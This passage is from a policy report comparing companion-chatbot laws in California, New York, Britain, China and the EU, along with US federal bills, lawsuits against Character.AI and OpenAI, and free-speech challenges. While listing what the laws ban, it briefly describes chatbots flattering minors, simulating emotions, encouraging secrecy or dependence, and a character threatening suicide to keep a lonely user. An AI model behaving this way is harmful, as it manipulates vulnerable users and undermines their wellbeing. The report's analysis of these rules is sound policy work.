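| China's draft measures of December 2025 | Those that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally | Remind users after two hours; get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship; have a person take over when a user threatens suicide | Regulators |
| EU AI Act | AI systems in general | Tell people they are dealing with AI; avoid harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices |

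Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* (2025) gives the starting date and daily penalty for New York's first law. The entries for Washington also draw on Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) and Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The Washington State Legislature acknowledged the case against over-restriction in its statute, *An Act Relating to regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots*, whose findings mention "accessible emotional support" as a possible benefit.

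### California's detailed defaults

From July 2027, Adam's Law (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) requires operators that admit minors to turn off persistent memory and push notifications by default. They must also limit minors to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and parents can block access for children under 16.

Memory rules are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. An operator may give them persistent memory by default if it has effective controls, such as ones that stop the chatbot from recalling and extending earlier conversations on dangerous topics. These teenagers may also reopen an old conversation, as long as the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile.

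The operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from engaging in certain behaviours with minors, including simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks, flattering excessively, and soliciting purchases to maintain the relationship. The chatbot also must not encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support. This wording still allows it to sympathise with a child about a bad day, as long as it doesn't encourage the child to keep returning for comfort.

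Most of these rules address the right problems, but three features of the law could have unwanted effects.

Excluding minors is much cheaper for an operator than protecting them. An operator that excludes them must check ages and publish how it does so, but it avoids the required risk assessments, default settings and audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he feared it could lead to a total ban for minors. Small operators may now exclude minors to save money, and their teenage users would lose whatever support the chatbots gave them.

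The audit requirement also leaves out the products that most need it. The first audits are due by January 2029, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. A startup group complained that the bill would cost small companies disproportionately, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. That concern is fair, but Character.AI, whose characters did badly in crisis tests, would almost certainly be exempt if it readmitted minors. Requiring small operators to use a cheap standard test such as VERA-MH would have been a better compromise.

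SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors before its replacement rules begin. The deletion has no delayed start, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, while the replacement rules begin on July 1. Read literally, the two statutes leave California's operators with no duty to send minors break reminders for those six months, but operators should keep sending them.

### New York's twelve banned features

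S9051B has fewer procedures and much broader prohibitions. For minors, and for users whose age the operator has not established, a chatbot may not:

1. suggest that it is a human or living character, or that it has human emotions
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
3. present output as its personal opinion, or make emotional appeals
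4. flatter the user or behave sycophantically
5. ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or raise them beyond a direct response
6. use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago
7. deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general bans by regulation
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
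10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help
11. put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
12. produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet on an earlier version of the bill, supports it as a way to stop chatbots from simulating companionship. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, raised the main difficulty when she questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

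The bans on encouraging suicide or secrecy are easy to defend, but the ban on playing a human character could rule out useful activities. A 17-year-old could not write a story by talking to its detective, and a 14-year-old could not rehearse a conversation with a chatbot playing a parent. The operator could offer narrated fiction and written scripts instead, though a script is a weak substitute for practice.

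Penalties could also be severe. California requires reasonable measures, which allows for occasional mistakes, but New York's prohibition has no such wording. If a chatbot sent New York's minors ten million replies a day and one in 100,000 contained a banned personal opinion, 100 replies a day would break the rule. The statute doesn't make clear whether each reply would count as a separate violation, but if it did, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. A cautious operator would make the chatbot colder toward minors, and probably less comforting.

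### Britain, China and the European Union

According to CMS, Britain's planned ban is narrow and would not affect most relational use. But the Online Safety Act 2023 already covers some chatbots. It applies to search engines, services that let users share content, and services that publish pornography. A site where users share the characters they create can therefore have duties to protect children from harmful material, even if it is not marketed for romance.

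China's internet regulator proposed more intrusive rules in its December 2025 draft. The draft would require a person to take over the conversation when a user threatens suicide, which could save lives but would be very hard to staff at ChatGPT's scale. It would also bar services from imitating the relatives of elderly users, so a widow in her seventies could not talk to a simulated husband even if the conversations comforted her. An operator entering the Chinese market should work from the final measures, because regulators often change a draft's wording.

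The European Union has no law specifically on companion chatbots. Its AI Act bans AI systems from manipulating people or exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or hardship, when these practices distort someone's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A character that threatens suicide to keep a lonely user from leaving might fall under this ban, but significant harm would be difficult to prove in milder cases. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 to use AI companions without parental consent.

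Data protection law has had more immediate effects in Europe. Italy's regulator blocked Replika in 2023 and fined the chatbot's maker €5 million in 2025, partly for failing to check users' ages.

### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

Congress has left most regulation of companion chatbots to the states. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The original bill would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, require them to verify every user's age, and require chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. Companies whose chatbots solicited sexual conduct from minors or encouraged suicide could face criminal fines of up to $100,000.

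A rival package of children's online safety bills in the House includes the milder SAFE Bots Act, which would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI and not licensed professionals, suggest a break after three hours, and provide crisis hotline details. Senators have backed a version of the Kids Online Safety Act that would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The House version introduced in December 2025 leaves out that duty.

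The two chambers also disagree about state law. The House bills would override state rules on the same subjects, so a weak federal law could cancel much of what California and New York have just enacted. A single standard would spare operators from following twelve or more different laws, but it would leave children less protected if it mostly required reminders.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to limit state AI laws, after the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them, with an exception for child safety. That exception would not necessarily protect rules for adults, such as New York's crisis protocol. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so operators still have to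 comply with state laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### Liability for harm

Families who sue chatbot companies rely mostly on older law. In a product liability case, the family has to show that the chatbot is a product, that its design was defective or its warnings inadequate, and that this caused the injury, all of which the company can dispute.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the *Garcia* case, arguing that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of free speech, barred the claims. In May 2025, the federal judge let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

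That distinction gives plaintiffs a way to bring claims, but the ruling has limited force. It was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and the January 2026 settlement ended the case before a jury could consider causation or an appeals court could review the reasoning. The Raine family's claims against OpenAI, filed in California state court, include defective design and failure to warn. The family faces the same difficulty in proving causation, and the *Garcia* settlement does not bind the court.

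Character.AI's bankruptcy creates another problem for injured users, because a bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the company and leaves its creditors to compete for whatever money is left. A right to sue is worth much less against the maker of a small companion app than against OpenAI.

States can also sue chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot harm suit by a state. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on September 28 asked a court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) suggests that Florida's suit could become a model for other plaintiffs. The order Florida wants would prevent minors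 from using ChatGPT for homework help as well as from having dangerous conversations with it. A court would issue that order after a hearing about one company, without the public debate that precedes a statute.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Consumer protection claims suit the available evidence better than claims about individual deaths, because a state can generally win by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular suicide. Companies therefore take a legal risk when they advertise a safeguard before it works reliably.

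The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has opened two kinds of inquiry. The first is a study, which the agency can conduct without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companions, make money from them and limit harm to children. The second is an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, in which the agency has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Neither inquiry is a finding against the companies.

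### Whether these laws restrict speech

The free-speech objection begins with the claim that a chatbot's words are protected expression, or at least that users have a right to receive them. If so, a law that bans particular subjects or opinions must pass the strictest constitutional test, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means.

In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Branum says that if chatbot output were unprotected, the First Amendment would not stop a state from forbidding chatbots to recognise more than two genders. She compares the chatbot cases to *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors. FIRE, a free-speech group, points to the many state social media laws that courts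 have blocked for similar reasons.

The main reply is that the laws regulate product design. California's attorney general made this argument about a social media law in Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025), citing companies' use of addictive features to keep children online. The reply is persuasive for some duties and weak for others:

- **Time limits and notifications** have the best chance of surviving, because they apply whatever the chatbot and user are discussing. A court might still ask whether two hours a day is too strict for a teenager who uses the chatbot to study.
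- **Statements that the chatbot is AI** compel a company to speak, but the statement is short, factual and hard to dispute. Warnings about health effects are more contestable.
- **Age checks** burden adults who want to stay anonymous. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites, but minors have no right to that material. They do have a right to discuss history or grief.
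- **New York's bans on opinions, relationships and emotional questions** are the most vulnerable. A judge would have to read the conversation to decide whether the chatbot had broken them, which makes it hard to call them rules about design.

Court rulings have been mixed. In June 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's social media restrictions for minors, a decision Masnick and Gellis criticise in *Netchoice stories*. The America First Policy Institute notes in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) that the Supreme Court has discouraged attempts to strike down a whole technology law at once. Opponents may therefore have to challenge individual duties, and New York could lose its ban on opinions but keep its ban on encouraging suicide.

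Two pending suits by NetChoice, a technology trade group, could affect New York's chatbot rules, although they concern social media. One challenges warning labels as compelled speech (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). The other seeks to block the SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). New York's chatbot law, S9051B, borrows that act's methods for checking age, but requires operators to use another reasonable method if the borrowed rules are not in effect. A win for NetChoice would therefore not by itself remove the chatbot law's age checks, though the same arguments could be used against them. xAI has also sued over a Colorado AI law, but that law concerns discrimination by high-risk systems (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*).

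### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot with persistent memory and admits users from the age of 16. In September 2027, a 16-year-old uses it for chemistry homework and then tells it about a painful break-up. She comes back the next day. These are the likely results in California and New York if the laws take effect as written:

| Situation | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
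| Establishing her age | The company can rely on the age range from her phone; on the web it needs another approved method | She can say she is 16; an adult has to pass an age check to get the full version |
| Remembering which chemistry topics she finds hard | Allowed by default if the memory controls are effective | Probably allowed, unless a court considers this a personal matter |
| Asking the next day how she feels about the break-up | Allowed if the memory controls permit it and the question does not encourage reliance | Banned as a use of old personal information, and probably as an unprompted emotional question |
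| Playing her former boyfriend so that she can practise a conversation | Allowed without romance | Probably banned |
| A third hour of homework in one day | Blocked unless a parent has changed the limit | Allowed |
| Saying that she plans to kill herself tonight | Refer her to a crisis service, and either alert a linked parent, if safe, or connect her directly to a helpline | Refer her to a crisis service, if the 2025 law covers the product |

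The New York company should offer the crisis referral whether or not the 2025 law covers its chatbot. The referral takes only a few lines of code, and leaving it out on the grounds that the product is marketed as a research assistant would be reckless.

Britain's planned ban would not apply to this chatbot, because it was not built mainly for sex or romance. If the chatbot searches the web or lets users share conversations, the company should check whether the Online Safety Act applies. The Children's Code, a set of British data protection standards for services that children are likely to use, requires profiling to be off by default unless the company has a compelling reason to turn it on. A memory system that builds a description of the girl's life should therefore start switched off. She could then turn it on herself, though in California that choice might belong to her parents.

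A company could build a separate version for each jurisdiction or apply the strictest rules from all of them to every minor. A single version would be easier to test, but it would combine California's time limits with New York's limits on memory and role-play, a combination no legislature chose. Separate versions are worth the extra work for a large company, but a small one would probably exclude everyone under 18 instead.

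### Where one duty makes another harder

Age checks reduce users' privacy, and New York's law limits that loss. Operators must offer more than one method, including one that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and must delete the information after the check. California instead lets operators skip age checks if they treat every user as a minor. This protects privacy but restricts adults, who could not have a romantic companion on those services.

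New York's memory rule could also interfere with safety notes like OpenAI's, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. S9051B classifies using a minor's health information from an earlier session as an unsafe feature, with no exception for safety. California's definition of persistent memory excludes information needed to protect the child. New York should add the same exception, because the current wording could stop a chatbot from connecting a teenager's suicide plan on Monday with a goodbye on Tuesday.

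The ban on unprompted emotional questions has a similar problem. If a teenager writes that everyone will be better off soon, a good chatbot asks directly about suicide. The operator can argue that the question responds directly to a warning sign, and the operator should take that legal risk. But a nervous company may instruct its chatbot to ask fewer such questions.

In California, after a serious self-harm incident or an alert to parents, the operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and may not delete the child's account. These records could help a family learn what happened or prove a case in court, but they could also expose a teenager who wants to put the episode behind them. The company should therefore prevent the chatbot and most employees from accessing the records.

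The law also protects children from dangerous parents inconsistently. When a suicide threat is imminent, the operator can connect the child to a helpline instead of alerting a parent, and it must not send an alert that risks serious harm to the child. But a separate section requires the operator to notify a parent "if practicable" once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, and that section does not repeat the exception for abuse. To avoid notifying the violent father of a girl like Amara, the operator would have to argue that a notice that endangers her is not practicable. California's legislature could remove the doubt by adding one clause.
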